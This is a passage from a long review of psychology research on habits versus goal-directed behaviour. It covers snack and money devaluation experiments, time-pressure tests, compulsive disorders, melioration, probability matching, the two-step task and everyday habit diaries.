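The last two experiments repeated the snack task without a scanner, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. In New York, people averaged about 1,900 presses with one day of training and about 8,600 with three. In the test, the one-day group sped up by 0.42 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and slowed down by 0.24 for the other, a gap of 0.66. The three-day group sped up by 0.44 and slowed down by 0.40, a gap of 0.84. People with more practice distinguished between the snacks at least as well as people with less. De Wit and colleagues calculated that the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did (a Bayes factor of about four), which is moderate evidence that it made no difference.

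The lack of a scanner might have mattered, because lying in one can be stressful and stress may make people rely more on habits. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues, including Tricomi and O'Doherty, therefore repeated the task in a scanner (*Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, 2023). Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated it in several laboratories. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that both teams got nearly the same result: people pressed less for the snack they had eaten, and the drop was similar after one day of training or three.

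### The case for habits after one day

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues then looked at how much each person had changed. In both studies, most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted their pressing, and the average drop came from a minority who changed a lot. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so effectively that many people have one after a single day, in which case two more days of training would add little.

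One day of practice may have been enough to form a habit. The one-day group in New York made its 1,900 presses in two eight-minute sessions. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a simple laboratory response can become habitual within a day if people repeat it about 1,000 times. If every press strengthens the habit, as in the value-free rule, even a learning rate of 0.01 would bring the habit's strength to more than 0.999 of its maximum after 950 presses on one key, and another two days of practice could not raise it noticeably.

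Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that a habit system that reached full strength so fast would be harmful, because people would form rigid responses in situations that were still changing. This argument concerns what habits are useful for, and people might still form habits too quickly in a laboratory task with no parallel in ordinary life. A better test is whether the people who kept pressing still wanted the snack.

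### The case for failed devaluation

Some earlier studies suggest that giving people their fill of a reward is a weak way to devalue it. Hogarth and Chase found that smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept responding to signals for cigarettes. They knew that they would want to smoke again later, so they had a reason to earn more. Schwabe and Wolf reported that people under stress kept working for a food after eating their fill of it. When Buabang and colleagues gave the food a bad taste instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it.

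Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money. They tested 123 students and left out 16 who had not learned which picture went with which reward. Of the rest, 55 trained for one day (two blocks of trials) and 52 trained for three days (twelve blocks). A successful press showed either a gold bar or a diamond. Both added the same amount to the student's final payment, which could reach €15.

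After training, the students received a message that, because of a crisis, one of the rewards, such as gold, would now reduce their money, so they no longer had a reason to collect it. The other reward stayed as attractive as before. The students rated both rewards from −5 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant), then took a self-paced extinction test.

Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost money and kept pressing for the other. The size of the difference did not depend significantly on training (p = 0.17). But the Bayes factor favoured no effect of training by only 1.6 to 1, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that practice makes no difference.

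The researchers also sorted the students by an index of how far each one had adjusted:

index = (change in pressing for the valued reward) − (change in pressing for the devalued reward)

If a student pressed three times per second for both rewards in training, then three times per second for diamonds and never for gold in the test, her index would be 0 − (−3) = 3. If she pressed equally often for both in the test, it would be 0. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single cluster of students who adjusted, but the best-fitting model had two, with 71 students who adjusted a lot and 36 who adjusted less. The cluster that adjusted more included 31 of the 55 students with one day of training (56 per cent) and 40 of the 52 with three days (77 per cent).

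More practice was therefore associated with more flexible behaviour, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. This result also doesn't fit the idea that everyone's habits had reached full strength on the first day, because then the two groups should have looked the same. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that students who knew the task better were less confused by the announcement. Even the cluster that adjusted less mostly changed in the right direction, and its average change was about as large as that of the people whom the earlier studies had counted as flexible.

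The index also misclassified some people. A student might press only once every five seconds for either reward. If she then stopped pressing for gold but kept the same rate for diamonds, her index would be just 0.2, and she might count as acting from habit. The data included students like this, who never pressed for the devalued reward in the test but fell into the cluster labelled insensitive.

### Did they still want the reward?

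The students who adjusted less also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant. Across all 107 students, the correlation between the adjustment index and the gap in ratings was 0.32. The students gave these ratings before the test, so they can't have made up a preference to explain their presses in it.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed both earlier data sets and found that how much the meal changed people's liking for the snacks correlated with how much they adjusted their pressing (0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's). People's hunger made no difference. In Gera's study, the people who kept pressing liked the snack they had eaten more than the others did. In Pool's, they seemed instead to have lost interest in both snacks, which would leave them no reason to press more for one than for the other, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

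These analyses were exploratory, and the correlations are small. Their squares suggest that differences in liking account for only about 4 to 10 per cent of the variation between people. The real connection could be stronger, because a single rating is a rough measure of what someone wants. Even so, failed devaluation may not explain everyone who kept pressing.

The switch to money also changed more than one thing. A warning that gold now costs money may make people monitor their actions more carefully than a full stomach does, and there was no comparison group that ate snacks. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the students formed habits in training, since anyone with enough time could have suppressed a habit. Their results make it unsafe to assume that continued pressing in the snack task is a habit, as researchers have done. Nebe and colleagues, for example,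 used the task without a longer-training group because they assumed that one day of training was enough.

### When waiting pays better than pressing

Contingency degradation avoids the problem of what people want, because the reward stays attractive. Molinero and colleagues used the coin task described earlier, in which pressing a key first brings coins and later brings fewer coins than waiting. Over three days, each participant practised with one shape about four times as often as with another. Participants could press once per second, so a rate of 0.9 means they pressed in nine seconds out of ten.

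| Experiment | Participants | Less-practised shape, training to test | More-practised shape, training to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.88 to 0.36 | 0.90 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.88 to 0.63 | 0.92 to 0.62 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91 to 0.38 | 0.91 to 0.40 |

People cut back by nearly the same amount for both shapes. In the first experiment, a comparison based only on each person's first test gave weak evidence of more persistence after more practice (p = 0.06). Molinero and colleagues planned the third experiment to check this with a much larger group, and the effect did not reappear (p = 0.38). Nebe and colleagues had also found no effect of practice in a similar task with four days of training, though they changed the odds often, which may have kept people alert.

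Some participants kept pressing when they should have waited. After each two-minute block, Molinero and colleagues asked everyone how much pressing had caused or prevented the coins. Participants who still thought pressing caused coins pressed more. Their belief was wrong, but pressing made sense given what they believed.

The results are evidence against the idea that a rigid link between the shape and the key controls behavior on its own. They are weaker evidence of planning, because a learner that relies on cached values would also have learned to wait. The test may also have been too easy, since people only had to stop responding to pass it.

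### Forcing a fast answer

If people have habits but can usually suppress them, researchers might detect those habits by giving people too little time to suppress them. Hardwick et al. (2019) tested this with a task in which participants learned the correct response to each of four symbols (described in Rafei et al. and Vázquez-Millán et al.). Some participants trained in one session and others over four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the symbols, and all the participants learned the new responses.

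In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth, whether or not they were ready. The symbol appeared at a different moment on each trial, so the time they had to prepare ranged from a fraction of a second to over a second. When they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often made the old response, and more often after long practice than after short. With more time, they gave the new response regardless of how long they had practiced.

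The errors people made under time pressure after the rule changed are the clearest laboratory evidence that practice gives people habits. The participants knew the new rule and could follow it when they had time, so confusion doesn't explain the errors. Practice increased the errors only up to a point. People who trained for several weeks did not make many more than people who trained for a few days. Other groups have since repeated the main finding.

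Luque and colleagues found something similar after devaluing an outcome. Participants who had trained for three days could choose the right response, but they were slower to switch from a well-practised response when they had half a second or less. The delay disappeared when they had four seconds. Because participants still did what they intended, counting their mistakes would not have revealed the habit.

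Hardwick's task changes which response is correct for a symbol. This shows that people had linked the symbol to the old response, but not whether reward strengthened that link directly or repetition alone formed it, as in a value-free habit. So even this evidence for habits isn't specifically evidence for the law of effect.

### The same training with two tests

Rafei and colleagues tested whether time pressure would also reveal habits after devaluation. Two groups completed the same online training of 1,440 trials over six days. Participants helped a character contact four organisations, shown as coloured buildings, either by phone or by bicycle. The right choice earned points and a picture of either people or a landscape, depending on the organisation.

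On the seventh day, 29 people took a devaluation test. For example, they learned that Sam was now bored with people, and that they would lose points unless they left alone the organisations linked to people. Another 28 took a remapping test, in which two organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. In both tests, participants had to respond on the third of three tones, and had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

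The remapping group's results matched Hardwick's. With less than half a second to choose, participants were correct on 89 per cent of trials for the unchanged organisations but only 64 per cent for the changed ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they made the old choice 28 percentage points less often than with the shortest times.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the devaluation group pressed slightly more for the unwanted outcome when they had more time. Two people who responded against the instructions caused much of this increase, and without them it was clear only between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds. People were also more likely to do nothing when rushed. With the shortest times, they failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials where they should have pressed. A simple count of unwanted presses would therefore make rushed people look less habitual than they were.

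To correct for this, Rafei and colleagues compared the two kinds of trial:

habit index = 1 − (share of presses for the wanted outcome − share of presses for the unwanted outcome)

For remapping, they subtracted the share of old responses to changed organisations from the share of correct responses to unchanged ones. Someone who did everything right would score 0 on either test. The table gives the averages from their statistical models.

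| Time to prepare | Devaluation | Remapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 seconds | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 to 1.1 seconds | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 to 1.4 seconds | 0.32 | 0.10 |

By this measure, people in both tests acted less habitually when they had more time, but the drop was far larger after remapping. One weakness of the index is that someone who guessed at random would score 1, the same as someone who always made the old response. Guessing can't fully explain the remapping result, because it would have lowered accuracy for both unchanged and changed organisations. But people had practised the new rule much less than the old one, and there was no group with little training to show how much that mattered.

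### Why the tests may measure different things

Suppose the woman who walks to the café every morning learns that it has moved from the right-hand end of her street to the left. She still wants coffee, so she still has to go out, but if she is in a hurry, she may turn right before she remembers. Remapping is like this. In devaluation, she no longer wants coffee and only has to stay at home.

Doing nothing is an easy choice for someone who is unsure. In Rafei's devaluation test, people who had no time to decide could do nothing, which was correct on trials where the outcome was unwanted. In the remapping test, doing nothing was always wrong, so people were more likely to give the old response they had partly prepared.

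The psychologists Du and Haith argue that choosing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting one. In their experiments, after one day of practice, people showed much stronger habits when they had to switch to a different response than when they had to hold one back. Practice also made it harder to hold back, but only with connections people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. A few days of training may be too little to make a response hard to stop.

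The tests also require different knowledge. Participants have to remember which response now goes with each building to pass the remapping test, whereas the devaluation test requires them to remember which outcome the building leads to and that this outcome is no longer wanted. Rafei and colleagues found that knowledge of the outcomes fell from 93 per cent correct on the first day to 79 per cent on the last. They corrected participants' mistakes before the test, but participants who had known less still tended to distinguish less between wanted and unwanted outcomes.

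That forgetting may be part of how a habit forms, since someone who responds to the building alone has no need to remember the outcome. But a participant who cared only about points could also forget whether a building led to people or to landscapes, and she would still be choosing her responses to earn points.

If both tests measured one general tendency to act from habit, people who did badly in one should do badly in the other. Martínez-López and colleagues found no correlation, in the same people, between errors after remapping and the delay that Luque's team had measured. Each measure was reliable, so random noise is unlikely to explain the result. A person can apparently be slow to drop an old response in one task but not especially slow to do so in another.

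### Habit tests and compulsive disorders

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash or check things repeatedly, even when they see no need to. Many researchers have proposed that such acts are habits that people can no longer control, and some make the same claim about addiction. Much of the evidence comes from devaluation tests, in which patients are more likely than other people to keep responding for an outcome after it has lost its value.

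One study tested patients with OCD using the pedals and shocks that de Wit and colleagues later used with students. After three practice trials with each signal, the patients did as well as other people. After another 30, they pressed more often than other people to prevent a shock from the disconnected electrodes. The patients may have formed habits faster, but the test may not measure habits that practice builds, because the students persisted no more after 33 trials than after two. De Wit and colleagues think it more likely that the patients had trouble with goal-directed control. A later brain-scanning study fits this view, since it linked the patients' errors to unusual activity in the caudate, a region involved in goal-directed learning. Still, the students' results don't rule out faster habit learning in OCD, because patients might form a habit after an amount of practice that has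 no effect on others.

Vaghi and colleagues used contingency changes instead, and found that patients with OCD pressed more than people without it when pressing had become less useful, even though they knew this. Molinero and colleagues point out that the patients mainly did so when pressing still brought more reward than waiting. If pressing brings a reward 60 per cent of the time, waiting brings one 30 per cent of the time, and pressing has no drawback, the best plan is to keep pressing. The patients could have been following that plan. Habit would be a better explanation if they had pressed more than others when pressing reduced their rewards.

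The connection also looks weak in the general population. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) tested 443 British adults online who reported no psychiatric condition. The participants pressed keys to avoid hearing a scream or metal scraping on slate. The researchers then turned one sound down to 15 per cent of its volume, and more than half of the participants never responded to the signal for that sound again.

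People who did respond reported stronger urges to press, as expected if the signal triggered the response. But persistence was not directly related to overall scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms, gambling, binge eating, binge watching or alcohol use. People who persisted more tended to be somewhat more depressed and anxious, and more depressed and anxious people had more of these symptoms. Persistence did have a small direct association with one measure of compulsive drinking. Sallie and colleagues warn that such small associations may matter little in practice. Some participants may have kept pressing on purpose, because a quiet scream can still be unpleasant and a key press takes little effort. However, persistence was unrelated to how unpleasant people said the sounds were.

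A better test would give patients and other people both short and long practice, confirm that each person no longer wants the outcome, and vary how long they have to respond. If patients form unusually strong habits, they should make more of the old responses than other people when rushed, and the difference should grow with practice. If they mainly have difficulty with goal-directed control, they should keep making the old responses even when they have plenty of time.

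## Choice experiments: following past reward or planning ahead

Devaluation tests check whether people keep working for something they no longer want. Choice experiments usually pay in money, which people go on wanting. In some of these experiments, the option that pays more now earns less in the long run, so someone who plans well should earn more than someone who goes by what has paid so far. These experiments therefore directly test the claim that people don't search for the action that would bring the most reward.

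### The matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed a law about how animals divide their responses between two options. The matching law states that the share of responses an option receives equals the share of rewards it provides:

B_A / (B_A + B_B) = R_A / (R_A + R_B)

B is the number of responses to each option, and R is the number of rewards from it. If a pigeon gets 40 helpings of grain from the left key and 20 from the right, it should make about two thirds of its pecks on the left. Sims, Neth and colleagues write in *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013) that the law and a later extension of it have described the choices of people and animals well in hundreds of experiments.

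Planning might also produce matching, even though behaviour that follows reward so closely looks like a result of reinforcement. The matching law describes only totals, and a planner's totals could be the same. With an interval schedule on each key, for example, a pigeon that planned well would also visit both keys, and would go more often to the one where food came due sooner. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a task in which matching earns the animal less reward than it could get.

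### Melioration

Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan proposed that matching results from a process they called melioration. In melioration, the animal compares how much reward each option currently gives per response and shifts towards the better one. It stops shifting when the two are equal (R_A/B_A = R_B/B_B), which is the matching law rearranged. The animal doesn't consider how its current choices affect the rewards each option will give later.

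In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) applied the idea to choices that people spread over months or years, such as how often to exercise and how much to save. They argued that people can consistently make such choices badly, even by their own standards.

Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to stay late at the office (A) or go home (B). Let x be the share of her last ten evenings that she spent at the office. The more often she stays late, the more tired she is and the less she enjoys either option, so A is worth 4 − 3x to her and B is worth 3 − 3x.

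| Share of recent evenings at the office, x | Worth of A | Worth of B | Average worth per evening if she keeps to this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On any given evening, staying at the office is worth 1 more than going home. But her average per evening is x(4 − 3x) + (1 − x)(3 − 3x) = 3 − 2x, which falls as x rises. If she has been going home every evening and stays late once, she gains 1 that night but raises x by 0.1 for the next ten evenings. This makes each of them worth 0.3 less, so she loses 3 over those ten evenings.

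A cached-value learner who kept trying both options would find A better each time and gradually shift towards working every night, while a planner who knew both formulas would always go home.

Rats and pigeons do poorly in tasks of this kind. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes experiments in which an animal chooses between a ratio schedule and an interval schedule. The animal's best plan is to work mainly on the ratio schedule and occasionally switch to the interval schedule to collect any reward that has become available. Most animals visit the interval schedule far too often, and typically miss between a quarter and a third of the rewards they could have earned. In one variant, pigeons made this mistake but did not meliorate fully.

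### People at the money machine

A 1986 experiment gave 17 people ten minutes to earn money with two keys. Each press earned two cents and started a wait before the next press. The wait was two seconds shorter after key 1, but the wait after either key grew with the number of times the person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. Pressing key 1 every time earned 67 per cent as much as pressing key 2 every time. None of the 17 found the best strategy. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40 per cent of them pressed it at least nine times in ten.

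Herrnstein and colleagues then looked for conditions that help people do better. Their participants played an on-screen "money machine" that dropped a coin from the left or right hopper after each key press. For some participants, the coins were all worth one cent but fell at different speeds, while for others they fell at the same speed but had different values. In both versions, one hopper was always better by a fixed amount for the current choice, but choosing it made both hoppers worse later, as in the office example.

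People chose the tempting hopper almost 80 per cent of the time when the coins differed in speed, but only about 30 per cent when the coins differed in value. The machine showed the value as a number, whereas people had to judge the speed for themselves. Participants also did better when payments depended on their last six choices than on their last 20, presumably because they could see the effect of a change sooner.

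These results suggest that people often fail because they don't notice how their choices affect later payments. Or they may notice but be too impatient to resist the faster coin. To test this, the researchers had 64 people both earn and lose coins. A person who is losing coins wants them to fall slowly. Picking the hopper whose coin falls faster now slows her losses in the long run, so impatience should help her. People did come slightly closer to the best strategy when losing coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so impatience probably explains only a small part of the mistake.

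The last experiment gave hints to two of its three groups of 12 people. Towards the end of the session, the group without a hint chose the tempting option 86 per cent of the time. The second group read that repeated choices might change the speed of payment, and chose it 73 per cent of the time. The third group learned exactly which option would speed up both payments if chosen repeatedly and which would slow them down, and chose the tempting option 40 per cent of the time.

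A written hint cannot change a value-free habit or a cached value, so the drop from 86 to 40 per cent is good evidence that beliefs guided many of these choices. People who had nearly always chosen the tempting option often explained afterwards that they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time. Their actions were goal-directed, since they chose what they thought would earn money quickly, but they were wrong about how the machine worked.

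Even in the group with the most explicit hint, only three of the 12 people came close to the best strategy, and two still nearly always chose the tempting option. Some participants said they hadn't fully believed the instructions because their payments seemed to contradict them. Several people in the two groups with hints stated a sensible rule after the session, though they had broken it on more than a quarter of the later trials. That looks more like a response to immediate reward than distrust of the instructions, unless they worked out the rule only when asked about it.

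### When a careful learner would make the same mistake

The best strategy in these tasks is hard to discover by experience. Suppose the woman in the office example has worked late every evening and decides to see whether going home is better. Her first evening at home is worth 0, the second 0.3, the third 0.6 and the fourth 0.9, all less than the 1 she got from each evening of working late. Her total doesn't catch up with what she would have got by working late until the eighth evening. If she gives up after three, she will conclude from good evidence that going home is worse.

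Sims and colleagues examined this difficulty in a version called the Harvard game, in which choices change the probability of winning money. After someone chooses the better long-term option ten times in a row, it pays 66 per cent of the time, while the tempting option would be certain to pay. Most participants ended up favouring the tempting option. The researchers then built a computer model to work out the best possible conclusions from each participant's own experience of the game. Even extensive experience could lead to the conclusion that the tempting option was better in the long run.

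Someone can therefore meliorate while trying to earn as much as possible. The model doesn't show that participants reasoned this way, and it takes their experience as given, though a good planner might have explored more before settling. Sims and colleagues also cite studies in which people recovering from drug addiction and people who scored high on impulsivity meliorated more than others, which points to weak self-control. But in another study they cite, people who had to remember something else during the game favoured immediate reward more, which suggests that finding the better strategy requires mental effort.

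*A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) also found that people chose the better long-term option when the two options differed in the size of the payments, but meliorated, choosing the option with the better immediate return, when they differed in the probability of payment. A period of practice without any reward could correct this mistake, which is hard to explain if reward alone teaches people which option to choose.

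### Guessing the less likely colour

People also make mistakes when their choices don't affect later payments. Suppose a light turns green on 70 per cent of trials and red on the rest, in random order, and you earn money for each correct guess. If you always guess green, you are right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess green on about 70 per cent of trials and red on the rest, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

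Despite its name, probability matching breaks the matching law. These people guess green only 70 per cent of the time, but get 0.49/0.58, or about 84 per cent, of their rewards from those guesses. With these odds, the matching law holds only for someone who always guesses the same colour. A cached-value learner that chose the colour with the higher estimated value would also settle on green, so following past reward doesn't easily explain the mistake.

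*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* suggests that people replace the question of what to guess with an easier one, how many greens and reds to expect, and then guess the two colours in those proportions. As support, it cites evidence that people with higher cognitive ability are more likely to guess the more common colour every time, a strategy they might work out by thinking the problem through.

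People also make this mistake less often when they have large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy tested these measures in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002) and found that all three helped. In each of their three experiments, large proportions of participants came to choose the better option consistently. Many people can therefore maximize their reward in a simple task, but this doesn't show how they do it, because feedback and practice would help both a learner who only strengthened rewarded choices and one who worked out the best strategy.

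### The two-step task

To tell planning from cached-value learning, an experimenter needs choices for which the two predict different behavior, even when the person understands the task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the best-known task of this kind for *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Participants choose between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other's. They then choose again and either win a reward or don't.

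Suppose a visitor takes either the red bus or the blue bus every morning. The red bus goes to the north side of town on 70 per cent of trips and to the south side on 30 per cent. The blue bus does the reverse. Each side has two cafés, and the chance of good coffee at each changes slowly, so she has to keep learning. One morning the red bus goes south, and she gets excellent coffee. Which bus should she take the next day?

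A cached-value learner credits the bus she took. If her learning rate is 0.2 and every estimate started at 0.5, the value of the red bus rises to 0.6 while the blue bus stays at 0.5, so she takes the red bus again. A planner credits the café. The best café in the south is now worth 0.6 to her and the best in the north 0.5, and she works out each bus from there:

red bus: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

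blue bus: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

She takes the blue bus, which has never led her to good coffee. The table shows which choice each kind of learner becomes more likely to make.

| Yesterday's trip | Cached-value learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual side of town, good coffee | Same bus | Same bus |
| Unusual side of town, good coffee | Same bus | Other bus |
| Usual side of town, bad coffee | Other bus | Other bus |
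| Unusual side of town, bad coffee | Other bus | Same bus |

Both learners rely on past reward, but only the planner combines it with knowledge of where the buses go.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a first choice after a reward, as cached-value learning predicts, but also took into account whether the route to the reward was the usual one. Researchers describe such behaviour with a weight w between 0 and 1:

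value of a first choice = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

A pure planner has a w of 1. The researchers had expected activity in the ventral striatum, which follows reward prediction errors, to reflect cached values alone. Instead it reflected predictions from both cached values and planning, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. This counts against the idea that the brain's reward signal comes from a separate system that doesn't use the structure of the task.

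The mixture doesn't show how well people could plan if they tried. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and researchers later developed a version in which planning earned more reward. People in the original task may have chosen not to make the effort.

Estimates of planning can also depend on how researchers analyse the choices. In one experiment in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, a fitted model indicated a great deal of planning, but people repeated rewarded choices even less often than a pure cached-value learner would. The paper suggests that people had forgotten some rewards because they had six options to track. If so, the planning weight w explained only part of their behaviour.

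### Planners with the wrong map

The psychologists Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised the more basic objection that each kind of learner can produce the pattern researchers attribute to the other. They showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) that a pure cached-value learner produces the planner's pattern under certain conditions.

This could happen if the southern cafés are much better than the northern ones for a long time. A cached-value learner will come to prefer the blue bus, which usually goes south. She has probably taken the blue bus both when she gets good coffee on the side of town her bus usually goes to and when she gets bad coffee on the other side, because the blue bus's rare trips go north, where the coffee is worse. In both cases she takes the blue bus again because she already prefers it, but an observer might conclude that she had reasoned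 about the routes.

A planner with a mistaken belief can also look like a cached-value learner. If the visitor finds good coffee in the south and thinks the red bus has permanently changed its route, she will take that bus again to return there. A researcher who assumes the visitor knows the true odds will count this choice as evidence of cached values. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that someone who plans with an incorrect model of the task could easily look like a mixture of planner and cached-value learner. It also reports ample evidence that participants often form incorrect models.

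In 2020 Feher da Silva and Hare reported that people who received more detailed instructions chose almost entirely like planners. Given this result, the mixture found in earlier studies is weak evidence that cached values guide people's choices. The result doesn't show that people never use cached values, since a careful explanation of a task gives people good reason to think about it. In daily life, people usually have to discover how their choices lead to results, as the participants at the money machine did.

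### Memory and repetition instead of reward

In the two-step task, researchers usually treat any behaviour that isn't planning as cached-value learning. The psychologist Anne Collins questioned whether people do much cached-value learning. She analysed a simpler task in which looking several steps ahead doesn't help, but the number of things to remember varies.

Participants saw one picture at a time, such as a cat or an elephant, and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, which stayed the same for the whole block. The screen then showed whether they had been right. Each block had two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. Collins used six data sets from this task and a seventh from a version with unreliable feedback. The seven data sets covered 594 people, including children as young as eight and 49 patients with schizophrenia.

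People soon made almost no mistakes with two or three pictures, as they would if they simply remembered what had worked, but they improved only gradually with six. The gradual improvement resembles cached-value learning. Earlier models explained it that way and used short-term memory to explain the rest of people's performance.

Collins tested that explanation by looking at people's mistakes. Suppose the second key is correct for the cat, and someone has pressed the first key twice and the third key once. If she learned from being wrong, her next mistake is more likely to be the third key than the first. With few pictures, people did avoid the mistake they had made more often. With six, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included six-picture blocks. Late in learning, people in two datasets even tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

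Random pressing can't explain this, because enough of it to hide the tendency would also have made people much less accurate than they were. Assuming that cached values change only after correct answers isn't enough either. Short-term memory still influences some choices with six pictures and would steer people away from their old mistakes, so something else must have been pushing them back towards those mistakes.

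In the best-fitting model, that something is a value-free habit, a tie between picture and key that grows with every press, right or wrong. The chance of a key press is a mixture of what memory and habit each favour, with memory's share given by

m = ρ × min(1, K/n)

Here n is the number of pictures, K is how many a person can hold in mind, and ρ is how much she relies on memory when it isn't overloaded. If K is 3 and ρ is 0.9, memory's share is 0.9 for up to three pictures but 0.45 for six. With six pictures, the habit therefore determines more of her choices, including some of her mistakes.

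Collins compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves when a model fits people's choices better and worsens with each number the researcher can adjust. Memory plus habit did better than memory plus cached values in all six datasets with reliable feedback. It had seven adjustable numbers and its main rivals had six or seven, so its advantage didn't come from greater flexibility. A model of the same kind also did better in the seventh dataset, where the correct key earned positive feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time. Collins also tried models in which cached values faded or people favoured particular keys, but neither change explained the mistakes.

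Wrong answers never weaken the habitual tie in this model, but reward could still affect how fast it grows. With reliable feedback, the winning version allows people to learn less from a wrong answer than from a right one. For example, a correct press might close a tenth of the gap to full strength and a wrong press only a twentieth.

### Trouble for both explanations

If Collins is right, neither following past reward nor planning ahead describes what her participants did. They improved gradually with rewarded practice, as the law of effect predicts, but her model explains this without a process that strengthens correct answers and weakens wrong ones. In her model, reward matters mainly because people briefly remember which key was right.

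The results also count against the view that a goal explains every choice. Participants were told to find the correct keys and knew that those keys wouldn't change within a block. Yet when they had too much to remember, they seem to have sometimes pressed a key because they had pressed it before, even when it had been wrong.

The damage to the goal explanation is smaller, however. The habit depends on memory to pick correct answers, as it did in Collins's simulations, and people who use memory to be right are plausibly pursuing a goal. The task can't confirm this, because nobody tested whether people would stop choosing those keys once they no longer cared about being right. In *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Collins and Cockburn had already warned that dividing learning into two systems can distort the questions researchers ask.

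A defender of reward learning could reply that the memory process is itself a kind of reward learning. In the equations, it stores the latest outcome for each picture and key, much as a cached-value rule with a learning rate of 1 would. Collins answers that the memory process has a small capacity and forgets quickly, unlike reward learning as researchers usually understand it.

Ordinary cached values may still play some part in Collins's results. A model with memory, habit and cached values fitted her data worse than the best model did, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes. Collins also acknowledges that in some studies that tested people again later, when short-term memory could no longer help, their choices were consistent with standard accounts of reward learning. Cached values may therefore contribute more in tasks that run over longer periods.

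### Newer models of reward learning

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) also gives memory a larger role, though it isn't a response to Collins. The researchers replaced parts of the usual learning models with artificial neural networks. Because a network can take almost any form that the data support, they could test whether any version of a given part would be good enough. The team included Daw, who led the work on the two-step task, and Miller, who helped to propose the value-free habit.

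On a large set of human choices, Eckstein and colleagues found that successful models needed several flexible memories that could keep a detailed record of the past, not just a single running estimate of reward for each option. This is strong evidence against the simplest cached-value models, because they fell short even when networks were used to help them fit. It is weaker evidence for Collins's alternative, since a rich memory of past rewards is different from a habit that largely ignores them.

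*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a more specific rule, based on a task in which people chose among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. In the model, the latest reward completely replaces the stored value of the chosen key, as if the person simply remembered that reward. The values of the other three keys move gradually towards the average of recent rewards.

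Under this rule, a reward of 80 points makes someone more likely to press the same key next time. If she presses it again and gets 30, the 80 no longer adds to that key's value, but it has raised the values of the other three, so it now makes her more likely to switch. The law of effect predicts instead that each past reward for pressing a key adds to the tendency to press it. The rule would suit someone who takes recent rewards as a sign of what the other keys might give, but a model can fit her choices even if she doesn't reason this way.

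## Habits in daily life

At home and at work, people choose what to do themselves and may repeat it for years, whereas in laboratory tasks they practise for a few days at most, with cues, actions and rewards chosen by the researchers. When psychologists asked people to record what they did on ordinary days, between a third and two thirds of it counted as habitual, depending on how the researchers defined a habit.

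### What students were doing on the hour

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They also rated how often they had done the same thing in the past month and how often they did it in the same place. The researchers counted an act as a habit if a student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location".

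In the first study, 70 students recorded one act whenever a chime sounded during a day, and 35 per cent of the acts were habits. In the second, 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime for two days, and 43 per cent were habits. The researchers had expected this increase, because people who can list only one act tend to choose the one that needs their attention. A student who is reading while she drinks coffee will probably write down the reading. Sleeping, waking, washing and grooming were the most habitual activities.

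The figure doesn't seem to be limited to students. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, put it at about 45 per cent across student and community samples. Quinn (2005), in *Habits Across the Lifespan*, found no overall relation between people's age and how much of their behaviour was habitual.

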